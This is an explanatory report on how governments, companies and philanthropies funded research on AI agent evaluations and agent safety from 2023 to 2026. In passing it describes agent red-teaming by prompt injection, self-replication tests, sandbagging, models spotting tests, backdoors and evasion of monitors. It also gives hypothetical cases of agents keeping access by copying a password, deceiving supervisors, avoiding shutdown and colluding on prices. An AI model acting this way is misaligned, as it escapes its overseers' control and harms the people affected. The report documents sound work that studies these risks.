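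So the companies have direct influence over the fund's management, but its published terms and grants contain no evidence that they suppressed a result. The Forum could reduce the remaining doubt by naming the reviewers and explaining what role, if any, its board plays in choosing projects.

### What became of the programmes in 2026

After OpenAI's agent grants closed, its calls were mostly about other subjects. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications before closing by the end of January 2026. OpenAI also committed $1 million, plus computing credits, to research on policy ideas after more than 400 people and organisations responded. In April 2026, it returned to agents with a fellowship for outside safety researchers. The fellowship's priorities included "agentic oversight", according to THE Journal's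 *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026).

The AI Safety Fund was nearly done issuing large open calls. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed only two rounds of grants and planned to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. According to the Forum's annual report, the fund totals $12 million, so at most about $2.8 million was left after the two rounds, before any running costs. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind took part in a new call on multi-agent safety.

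Apollo turned its work on monitoring into a business. In January, Apollo Research (2026) described plans to sell safety tools, first to companies at the forefront of building or using agents. By July it had compared 16 models as monitors of coding agents (Apollo Research, *From Research to Product*). It had also run a pilot test of the system Anthropic uses to allow or block actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. Apollo was therefore testing one of Anthropic's safeguards within a year of receiving a grant from a fund Anthropic supports. This gave its research a direct practical use, but it also makes it more important to establish Apollo's independence from the developers.

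Anthropic also began giving a METR team employee-like access to its systems, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Such access could let outside evaluators examine work that a grantee restricted to deployed models could not see, though Anthropic would still control it.

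## Government programmes that paid for agent tests and agent safety, 2023–2026

The UK government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) paid outside researchers to study agents. The government had set it up in the run-up to the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023. The institute tests advanced models itself, some before release, so it could use outsiders' agent tests directly. By November 2024 it was taking applications for both a bounty for agent tests and a round of grants for research on how AI affects society. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and opened two more grant programmes that year.

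### A bounty for agent tests and scaffolds

*Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, asked for tests of whether a model can carry out risky tasks on its own. Its example was an AI system copying itself across the internet, an ability ARC Evals had tried to measure in 2023. The institute also offered to buy or license scaffolds that make agents better at planning, execution and coding.

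Open Philanthropy had refused to fund better agent designs, but the institute wanted them because a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. BountyBench later showed how large this effect can be. However, a scaffold that improves a model's performance for a government tester would do the same for a company, so the purchases carried some risk of speeding up agent development. The institute could reduce that risk by keeping the scaffolds private.

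Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. Those whose designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing and built the test with feedback from the institute. They received the bounty only if the finished test met the criteria. The original announcement left the amount to the institute's discretion. On a later version of the page, UK AISI said it expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. It also moved the deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because of higher than expected interest.

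At the top hourly rate, £15,000 pays for 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's work. Open Philanthropy's usual minimum grant of $300,000 would have paid for roughly 15 tasks at £15,000 each. A bounty of this size suited an engineer who already had a good idea and could build it quickly.

A bounty also puts more of the risk on the developer. A university team with a grant can pay its staff even if its benchmark turns out to be mediocre, but a developer whose test failed the institute's criteria would have received £2,000 towards computing and nothing for their time. The institute reduced this risk by promising to tell people as early as it could how likely they were to be paid, and by offering to match applicants who had similar ideas.

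### What a submitted test had to contain

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, required every test to run in Inspect, the institute's open-source software for evaluating models, and to score itself without human grading. Developers had to provide a record of a leading model or a person completing at least one version of the task. They also had to run the test on a leading model and check the logs for broken tools and other faults.

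Several of the recommendations address problems in the 2023 benchmarks. Black and colleagues warned that an overly strict answer format can make a model look less able than it is, as may have happened in AgentBench's database tasks. They wanted developers to ask experts how they would do a task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier than it looks. They also discouraged developers from asking a model to rate an agent's output with a number, since such ratings are often inaccurate or biased.

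Suppose a developer wants to test whether an agent can copy itself to a new server. The standard rules out encouraging an agent to do anything unsafe or illegal in the real world, so the developer would build an imitation cloud computing company and give the agent pretend money to spend there. Renting the server, moving the files and starting the copy could each be a separate subtask, and one longer task would cover the whole process. The main score would be pass or fail, with extra measures of how far the agent got. The test's weakness is that the imitation company probably has no fraud department to notice suspicious activity.

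Open Philanthropy's example task of arranging a meal for four could not have met the UK standard, because it needed a human judge. Automatic scoring makes sense for an institute that has to repeat its tests on each new model. But it also steers developers towards tasks that a program can check, and much important work, such as managing people or judging whether an experiment is worth doing, cannot be checked this way.

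The standard recommended tasks that were unlikely to be saturated within 12 to 24 months. Cybench took about 18 months to saturate, which is reasonably good by this measure. An institute that expects its tests to saturate this quickly has to keep buying new ones, so one round of bounties is enough only temporarily.

Accepted tests went into the institute's private collection. Each one contained a distinctive string of characters, which helps the institute detect whether the test is in a model's training data. Keeping the tests private avoids the problem that Cybench had with published solutions, but it means other researchers cannot check them for mistakes, as auditors did with the first version of CVE-Bench. It also makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether the bounty was good value.

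The bounty influenced other funders. In a 2025 call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed the institute's request and METR's own task bounty as examples of different views on how to design tests, while not necessarily endorsing every choice. It also encouraged applicants to use Inspect, which would let the institute run their tests with little extra work, even though it had not paid for them.

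### Prizes for attacking agents

The institute also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in sponsoring a contest in which people tried to make agents misbehave. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and had a prize pool of $171,800. Entrants attacked agents running on several anonymous models, directly or indirectly, for example by prompt injection. Each week the organisers added new kinds of misbehaviour for entrants to aim for.

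Open Philanthropy had excluded tests of this kind from its 2023 call. A prize is a good way to find an agent's weaknesses because the organisers do not need to know in advance which attacks will work, and hundreds of people may try ideas that a small research team would never think of. But the results cannot show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because entrants keep trying until something works and have no reason to report failed attempts.

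The US government helped judge the contest but did not fund it. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April, four days before the contest ended, that the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) had joined its UK counterpart as a judge. The US institute's staff were to help assess entries on agent failures, misuse, bypassed instructions and cases where an agent refused something it should have done.

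### The Systemic Safety Grants

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government promised up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from the risks of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The grants were for work on problems that appear once AI systems are in use in hospitals, banks, courts and telephone networks. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited applications from UK-based researchers in any field who had a university, business, charity or public body to receive the money. Teams could include members from abroad.

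The programme covered agents from its first call. Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* gives three examples of suitable research: measuring or reducing the harmful side effects of AI systems that act autonomously on digital platforms, building trust in authentic media, and protecting infrastructure such as energy supplies from AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Over 300 teams applied. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, or about one in fifteen applicants. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, less than half of what the government had promised in Seoul.

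Six of the 20 titles in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* refer to agents or agentic AI:

- The University of Oxford is studying the safety of agents that work through a computer's operating system, including how to evaluate and certify them.
- A second Oxford team, with McGill University and the research institute Mila, is working on trustworthy agents for judging whether information is true.
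- Ulster University is examining the use of agentic AI in judicial decisions.
- The University of Edinburgh is studying how agents behave in competitive and cooperative games.
- The University of Leeds is looking at strategic decisions and cooperation among agents in telecommunications.
- King's College London is evaluating cooperation in systems of generative agents.

At £200,000 each, these six could have received at most £1.2 million. The true share of work on agents may be higher, because some other projects, such as a guide for investment strategies, could involve agents without mentioning them in the title.

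The Edinburgh, Leeds and King's projects concern groups of agents. Tests of a single agent can miss problems that arise only in a group. For example, if two shops each use an agent to set prices, both agents might behave well on their own but learn from each other's reactions that neither gains by cutting prices. Customers would then pay more, although nobody had told the agents to collude. The institute said the work on games should help explain how competition or collusion can emerge without the designers intending it.

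Games are a cheap way to study this, but cooperation in a game may be weak evidence of behaviour in a market. The Leeds project has the advantage of studying a real industry. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gave February 2025 as the planned date for the awards, nine months before the companies' AI Safety Fund made grants for research on networks of agents.

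### The Challenge Fund

The UK government opened a £5 million programme on 5 March 2025, announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the full budget would cover at least 25 grants. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

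The area closest to agents was control, which covers ways for people to monitor an AI system and step in, even if the system is acting on its own. For example, a bank that lets an agent move money needs a way to notice a suspicious transfer and stop it before the money has gone. The fund had no separate budget for agents, and UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute's page on the programme, names no winners. The fund's terms alone do not show how much money went to research on agents.

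The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, the fund stayed open until 1 August, almost five months after it launched. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest and could expect an answer within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spent about two weeks improving the proposal with one of the institute's research staff, and a decision was due within four weeks of the full application.

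The institute paid grantees monthly in arrears, after they had reported on agreed milestones. It would consider a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. This made the grants much less useful to small organisations. A grantee spending £200,000 over five months would need about £40,000 for wages and other costs before the first payment arrived. A university can usually cover that, but a new nonprofit with three employees might not.

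Governments have an interest in what this research finds. The UK government said the fund would increase public trust in AI and so help businesses adopt it, as part of its plan for economic growth. Good safety research may well have that effect. But a study that found agents unfit for hospital work would slow adoption, and a government that had promised growth from AI would have some reason to wish the study had not been done. Companies that fund safety research have a similar conflict of interest, although a government doesn't depend on sales of a particular model.

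### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest programme opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition and compared it with about $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Universities, nonprofits, start-ups and independent teams could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

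UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asked researchers to work on either how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, or how to design systems that do not try. A monitor for scheming addresses only the first problem, because catching a harmful action does not make the agent less inclined to attempt it.

The programme drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and, in February 2026, announced 60 awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, which is more than twice the maximum for a Systemic Safety Grant.

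The three projects that the institute described at length are mostly theoretical:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own, so the project is partly an alternative to building agents.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. They are also studying what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
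- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

None of these is an agent benchmark, but the institute chose them to illustrate the programme's range, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the £27 million was for work on agents.

Another award is more directly relevant to agent tests. ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, reported that five of its researchers would work full time for two years on whether models can detect when they are being tested. A model could, for instance, recognise a test because it uses an imitation cloud company with no other customers. The model might then behave well during the test and badly afterwards, or hide an ability it would use elsewhere. Either would undermine the test's construct validity, and better tasks alone might not fix the problem.

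The award also shows that the published time limits were flexible. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but four to six months for those the institute funded directly. The ELLIS grant runs for the full 24 months, although it came from the UK government department to which the institute belongs. Four months would have left little time to hire researchers, and one applicant had asked how a team could recruit them if the project had to begin two weeks after the decision.

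OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of this programme's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were also partners. Government bodies from Canada and Australia joined, as did the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK funder with its own agent programmes. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder could score applications by its own criteria. This meant the companies' interests could affect which projects were chosen. Their influence was limited because a panel that did not include the applicants' advisers assessed the final proposals, and because a project rejected by one funder could still be supported by another. However, the institute did not say in its announcement which funder had paid for which project.

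In February 2026 UK AISI said that the next round would open that summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

### How the ways of paying compare

The institute also buys research under contract. One notice on Find a Tender, the government's website for larger contracts, describes an agreement to supply research and evaluations on AI security risks. The institute weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. It awarded the contract without first publishing a call, so researchers who didn't know about it could not propose a better idea.

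| Method | Speed | Control over the work | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for agent tests | Just over four months from the announcement to the last date for finished tests | The developer proposes a task, and the institute sets the format and can reject the result | Accepted tests stay private |
| Prize for attacks on agents | Four weeks of competition | The organisers choose the targets, and entrants choose the attacks | Anyone can see the rules and the prize money |
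| Grant from the Alignment Project | 14 to 16 weeks planned from opening to decision, then months or years of research | The researcher proposes the question, and the institute advises and checks milestones | The institute names projects, and applicants must plan how to share their findings |
| Contract for research and evaluations | No public competition to wait for | The institute specifies what it wants | The government publishes a notice of the award |

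The bounty produced finished tests in little more time than the Alignment Project planned to spend choosing its grantees. Speed is valuable because models improve so quickly. A team with a two-year benchmark grant has to guess at the start how hard to make the tasks for models that do not exist yet. If it guesses too low, the benchmark may already be saturated when it comes out. A developer who spends two weeks on a task can try it on the latest model and make it harder before submitting it.

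However, a bounty works only if the funder can describe what it wants clearly enough to recognise it on delivery. The institute could do that for a self-contained test that runs in Inspect, but not for research on collusion between agents, because nobody yet knows which behaviour to look for or how to score it. Grants give researchers a year to find out, and the funder accepts that some projects will produce nothing it can use.

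The institute's private tests and its published grants also serve different audiences. A minister may accept the institute's word on whether a new model is dangerous, but a company or foreign government that doubts the result of a secret test cannot check it. Public benchmarks such as Cybench allow that check, at least until models have learned the answers.

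## Open Philanthropy's two calls of early 2025

Open Philanthropy opened two calls in early 2025, when leading models were already scoring close to the maximum on several public tests. The first, announced in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better evaluations of what AI systems can do, and closed on 1 April. The second was for technical safety research and closed on 15 April. It covered 21 research areas, including several on why agents misbehave, and Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months.

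### Evaluations that decisions depend on

The November 2023 call had aimed to bring experts closer to agreement, but they still disagreed. The web page for the evaluation call, now on Coefficient Giving's site, cites machine-learning experts surveyed in 2023. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2048, and the same chance of being able to do every occupation by 2120. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 72-year gap suggests that their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

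The new call also had a more practical purpose, because AI companies had begun to make if-then commitments, which depend on accurate tests. In these commitments, a developer promises a specific response, such as pausing training until it has better safeguards, if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. If a test overestimates the model's ability, the developer stops unnecessarily, and if it misses the ability, the developer continues past the point where it promised to stop.

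Open Philanthropy saw three obstacles to relying on such tests, and the call addressed each in a separate part. Existing benchmarks were too easy and covered too few dangers, researchers were bad at interpreting and predicting scores, and outside testers had too little access to models.

When a staff member posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that nobody could base a decision on results from Cybench or RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. The staff member replied that companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not settle these decisions in the long term. They added that both benchmarks were useful but imperfect and would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

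That reply is a large concession. It also leaves open how anyone would act on the scores, the gap Nate Soares pointed out in 2023.

### Named threats and longer tasks

The 2023 call had covered any work with massive economic effects or massive risks. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks only for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of threatening billions of lives. It named four:

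- doing the work of top AI researchers and engineers
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar and hostile surroundings, such as a new game, a cyberattack or a contest for resources
- undermining human oversight, for example through scheming, persuasion or awareness of being in a test
- carrying out a cyberattack from beginning to end, with scores that correspond to what particular kinds of attacker can do.

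Applicants could propose other abilities but had to explain how a catastrophe would depend on them. The call therefore no longer covered ordinary office work. It also no longer covered general programming, because Open Philanthropy preferred tests of dangerous abilities to tests of the skills that lead up to them. The list also omitted biology, the subject of the largest grant from the 2023 call.

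Open Philanthropy meant AI research to stand in, to some extent, for biology and other sciences. It expected agents to master AI research first because the experiments give quick results, need little physical work and resemble a lot of existing training data, and because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research. A high score could therefore be an early warning for weapons research, though it would not show that an agent could run a laboratory.

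The table compares the criteria of the two calls.

| | 2023 benchmark call | 2025 evaluation call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Real jobs and crimes with massive effects | Abilities that a specific catastrophe would depend on |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours for a typical expert | Probably days or more, and difficult even for the world's best experts |
| Construct validity | One of three priorities | Required, preferably with tasks that are bottlenecks for the threat |
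| Continuous scale | One of three priorities | A bonus |
| Scientific rigour | Desirable, but the funder would give some of it up | Required |
| Purpose of a high score | To make sceptics take rapid automation more seriously | To give compelling evidence that an agent could cause serious harm |

Open Philanthropy called the last of these "ruling in" a risk. Most earlier tests, including the ARC Evals tasks of 2023, could only rule a risk out, because a model that passed them gave little evidence that the risk was real.

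A benchmark meant to show that an agent poses a risk has to include the hardest steps. For example, it might require an agent to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, enter a guarded network through it and stay there unnoticed for a week. Success would leave little doubt about the risk, but failure is less informative, because a criminal could do the one step the agent failed and leave the rest to it. The evidence also comes late, because the dangerous ability already exists by the time an agent passes.

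Hard tasks alone would not be enough to rule a risk in. Open Philanthropy thought that doing so would probably also take a determined effort to get a model's best performance, more testing after release, and close work with specialists in each danger.

Making the continuous scale optional is the least convincing change, because sudden jumps in scores are a bigger risk when every task takes days. Open Philanthropy still encouraged partial credit but didn't require it.

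The stricter rules on rigour are easier to defend. Applicants had to describe their prompts and scaffold clearly, and Open Philanthropy wanted them to keep a representative set of tasks private. If an agent then scored much higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, that would suggest the model had seen the answers in training, which is hard to detect with a fully public benchmark like Cybench.

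### FrontierMath and the problem of saturation

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks hard enough to resist saturation and gave FrontierMath as an example of a challenging benchmark. FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems that range from PhD level to open research questions. Leading models scored below 2% when it came out, but by the time of the call OpenAI was reporting 25% for its model o3. OpenAI had access to the benchmark and had run the test itself, with far more computing power than earlier models had used.

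Open Philanthropy also linked to a prediction market on whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that level on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, scoring 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

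Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the early failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced the corrected set as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 had been faulty, a model that solved every sound problem would still have scored about 58%, so most of the rise from 5% must be real.

Open Philanthropy's other example of a challenging benchmark, Cybench, was saturated by February 2026, about a year after the call opened. A team that started a two-year benchmark project in the summer of 2025 would have seen both examples stop being challenging before it finished. Agent tasks that take days may last longer than mathematics problems, because a problem with a single checkable answer is convenient to train on. Even so, these two benchmarks were hard for experts and still lasted far less time than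 the forecasters' question about 2028 implied.

### How to read a score, and who gets to test

The second part of the evaluation call was about interpreting scores. A company can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on selected examples), so a test result can become outdated without a new model coming out. Evidence conflicted on how much such changes matter. Open Philanthropy cited a study in which fine-tuning raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points while improvements to the agent made no statistically significant difference. It also cited METR's evaluation of o1-preview, in which changes to the scaffold improved the results significantly.

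Another aim was to predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones. *Observational Scaling Laws*, a paper Open Philanthropy wanted others to build on, broke LLMs' abilities down into three underlying components. Each component rises by a roughly constant amount every time developers double the computing power. If this also held for newer models and for agents, a tester could run cheap tests on every model and save a long hacking exercise for the few that might succeed.

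A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To study how well testers can uncover hidden abilities, researchers can train a password-locked model, which performs poorly unless the prompt contains a password. Testers then try to bring out its full ability without the password. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much the testers missed. In one study that Open Philanthropy cited, fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities efficiently.

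The third part was about outsiders' access to models. Companies were expected to tighten security as their models became more valuable, which could make outside testing harder. Open Philanthropy asked what an auditor needs to see to judge a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It also asked how to test models that a company uses only internally. The AI Safety Fund's agent call, which closed just before this one opened, had excluded tests of unreleased models from funding.

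Cryptography could reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. A zero-knowledge proof could let a company show that a particular model had produced a set of answers, without revealing the model's weights. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, could run the test without letting the company read the questions or the auditor copy the model. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these methods would need significant breakthroughs before they worked on the largest models. Agents add to the difficulty because the proof would also have to cover what happens when the model uses outside tools.

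### What applicants preferred to build

A week before the deadline, one of the staff promoting the call published *Evals projects I'd like to see*, which asked for different proposals. The call had drawn many strong proposals for new benchmarks of dangerous abilities, but plenty of easy and valuable work remained in the call's other two parts. The staff member was most excited about access. Suggested projects included a comparison of tests by companies, governments and independent groups, and common rules for reporting how much effort testers had put into their prompts and scaffolds.

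The appeal suggests that researchers preferred building benchmarks to working out how to interpret them or how to get access to models. This may be because benchmark builders had a successful call to learn from and could produce a named product that others can use and cite, while work on access depends on companies that may not cooperate. An expression of interest took at most an hour, so the appeal could have brought in some people who already had an idea, but a week was too short to assemble a team of cryptographers and auditors.

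One of the staff member's suggestions was that someone systematically measure how scaffolds, computing power and fine-tuning raise a model's scores. A commenter raised the old concern that this would teach developers how to make models more capable, and proposed instead applying improvements to an old model in the order they were discovered. The staff member liked the idea but pointed out that only tests on leading models show the upper limit of what those models can do. The staff member thought such research was unlikely to speed up AI much if people outside the leading companies did it, but that it might make sense to keep the methods private.

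### The technical safety call

The technical safety call was much broader. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million and would pay for almost anything from model access for one experiment to a new research organisation. Professors could apply for money to start a laboratory, and graduate students could apply too. Applicants again began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy said the call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding, and that it could spend well over $40 million if the proposals were good enough.

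Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and warned applicants that it would hold proposals in three others to a high standard: designs for more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. The list reflected what its staff knew about, and Open Philanthropy said these were not meant to be objectively the most important subjects.

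Much of the reasoning behind the call was about agents. By early 2025 the best agents could match experts on some realistic tasks that take people a few hours, though they still failed at many that an expert can finish in a day. Open Philanthropy thought AI systems might be able to do most knowledge workers' tasks within a few years. If companies and governments then gave agents important work, an agent that had accidentally developed goals of its own would be well placed to pursue them. Open Philanthropy considered such goals plausible but unproven, and pointed out that AI systems had sometimes acted strategically to avoid being switched off or retrained.

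### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

"Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" was the favourite area most directly about agents. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) asked for research on inputs that lead a model to competently pursue a goal its developers had tried to rule out. It did not want cases where a model invents a fact, misunderstands a request or gets sidetracked, because it expected developers to fix those failures as they made models more capable.

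Open Philanthropy preferred studies of agents because a series of actions makes a goal easier to recognise than a single answer does. An agent asked to clear out old files might delete the wrong folder by mistake because two names look alike. It might instead come across a notice that it will lose access to the system that evening, and copy a password so that it can get back in. If it does the same when researchers reword the notice, and finds another way in when they remove the password, it is working towards something nobody asked for. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no sharp line between these two kinds of failure.

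It also preferred misbehaviour that arises by accident to misbehaviour that an attacker provokes. It wanted clear violations, such as a model doing a task it refuses when asked directly, because those show how well developers can instil a rule when they try.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call excluded tests of jailbreaks and of alignment, the two halves of this area. That made sense for a call about what agents could do. An agent's inclinations matter little when it can barely use a website, but they matter more once companies trust it with hours of work.

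Accidental misbehaviour is hard to study because nobody knows in advance what will trigger it. One proposed project would search the records of real agents at work, leaving out any session in which someone was trying to cause trouble. Finding enough records would be difficult. Another idea was to use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, because inputs with low perplexity are more likely to resemble what an ordinary user would write.

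Researchers had published experiments in which models seemed to deceive their supervisors without being told to, but the scenarios were somewhat artificial. Open Philanthropy suggested changing one part of a scenario at a time to find out what triggers the deception, and trying to measure whether the model is only playing a role. It had also heard anecdotally that agents are easier to jailbreak when a task contains artificial details, such as a name like John Doe or an unrealistic website, so a test with such details could make an agent look easier to misuse than it is.

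A second favourite area was training a model never to attempt a competent violation. The usual method, adversarial training, is to search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. According to Open Philanthropy, this generalises poorly to new inputs and makes models less capable overall. In latent adversarial training, researchers instead search the model's internal activity for patterns that produce bad behaviour, so they don't have to find the inputs that would cause it. One problem is deciding how widely to search. Too narrow a search misses rare but serious behaviour, and too wide a search turns up internal states that no real input could produce.

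Projects in this area had to improve the model itself, so adding a second model to monitor for problems did not qualify. Open Philanthropy saw value in monitors but thought it risky to rely heavily on them when a person or the agent itself might learn to evade them. A separate area it favoured covered tests of whether AI oversight systems still work when the AI tries to evade them.

Several other areas also dealt with agents:

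- Backdoors. Researchers deliberately build a model that misbehaves when it meets a certain trigger, then check whether safety methods can detect or remove the problem. Open Philanthropy compared this to a medical challenge trial, in which volunteers agree to be infected so that doctors can test a treatment.
- Rules. Researchers would find out which rules agents break readily and which they tend to keep.
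- Monitoring from the inside. A simple program called a probe reads a model's internal activity for signs that an agent is doing something subtly harmful.
- Concealment. Tests would show whether a model is able to hide dangerous behaviour, regardless of whether it does so.

The last of these is closest to the 2023 call because it measures an ability. It also overlaps with the evaluation call, which covered scheming and sandbagging.

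### What the calls paid for

Open Philanthropy published a total for its 2023 benchmark call. The web pages for its two 2025 calls include neither a total nor a list of grants, so the results of those calls are much harder to determine.

One confirmed grant from the evaluation call went to Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford, who had also led the earlier project on research ideas. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* lists $1,922,145 over two years for measuring AI abilities in ways less affected by factors such as style and scale. Style can mislead a test when a grader gives a fluent or well-formatted answer more credit than its content deserves. The project belongs to the science of evaluation, one of the two parts for which the staff member had asked for more proposals. The notice names no resulting benchmark or paper, and one grant is not enough to tell how the rest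 of the money was divided.

TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute at Ohio State University, announced in September that two grants from the technical safety call had gone to Huan Sun, a computer scientist there. One funds research on how agents that operate a computer can depart from what the user wants even when the input is harmless. Open Philanthropy had asked for research on almost exactly this kind of accidental misbehaviour. Sun had co-written Mind2Web, a 2023 agent benchmark, so the call funded at least one benchmark researcher to study how agents go wrong.

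Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, including those made outside the call, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The call helped bring about the increase, according to the letter. If Open Philanthropy spent only the $40 million it had planned, the call accounted for about a quarter of the 2025 total, but the funder had left itself room to spend more.

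The letter also explains why the funder expected an open call to work. Better models had made useful safety experiments easier to run, so by early 2025 the field had promising research directions but too little money and too few people. Those were good reasons to publish a long list of topics and invite strangers to apply. The funder also changed its approval process for this call so its staff could decide faster.

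### From research areas to founders

By 2026 Coefficient Giving had shifted to asking people to start large new organisations, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund them. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants wrote that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could achieve more by founding projects. Coefficient Giving also wanted existing grantees to plan on a larger scale, with bigger computing budgets and salaries high enough to compete for the best researchers.

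In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and the growth of the field, a wider category than the one in the CEO's letter. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, was four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the whole technical safety call. The grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had commented on a draft of the 2025 evaluation call. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, partly to expand its work on benchmarks.

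Decisions also became quicker. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. In the 2025 technical safety call, the planned time between a full proposal and a decision had been about two months.

Coefficient Giving described itself as having more money than staff, and large grants to founders suit a funder in that position. But for a researcher with a good idea for a $200,000 agent benchmark, a call that lists the problems the funder wants solved is more useful than an invitation to found an institute.

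## Calls on security and on agents that interact, 2025–2026

Calls in 2025 and 2026 continued to list specific problems, but more of them came from other funders and focused on groups of agents. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited proposals in February 2026 for a £49.8 million programme on trust between agents. In June, ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org in offering up to $10 million for research on agents that belong to different owners.

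### What a test of one agent can miss

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced the $10 million call, says that most safety evaluations test a model in isolation. Such tests can miss unplanned collusion between agents. The University of Edinburgh is using UK government funding to study this collusion in games.

Suppose two canneries each use an agent to buy apples from the same growers, who have 100 tonnes to sell every week and no other buyers. A tonne is worth £650 to either cannery. The agents can offer £500 or £400 a tonne, and all offers are public. The growers sell everything to the higher bidder, or half to each if the offers are equal. Each agent's only instruction is to make as much profit as it can over the season.

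| Offers per tonne | Cannery A's weekly profit | Cannery B's weekly profit | Growers' weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both offer £500 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £50,000 |
| A offers £500, B offers £400 | £15,000 | £0 | £50,000 |
| Both offer £400 | £12,500 | £12,500 | £40,000 |

Both agents start by offering £500. One week, cannery B's agent offers £400 and buys nothing, but repeats the offer. Cannery A's agent sees this and offers £400 too, and both canneries now make £12,500 a week. Either agent could go back to £500 and make an extra £2,500 that week. But the other would then match the offer, and each cannery would make £5,000 a week less than at £400. Both agents therefore stay at £400, which costs the growers £10,000 a week.

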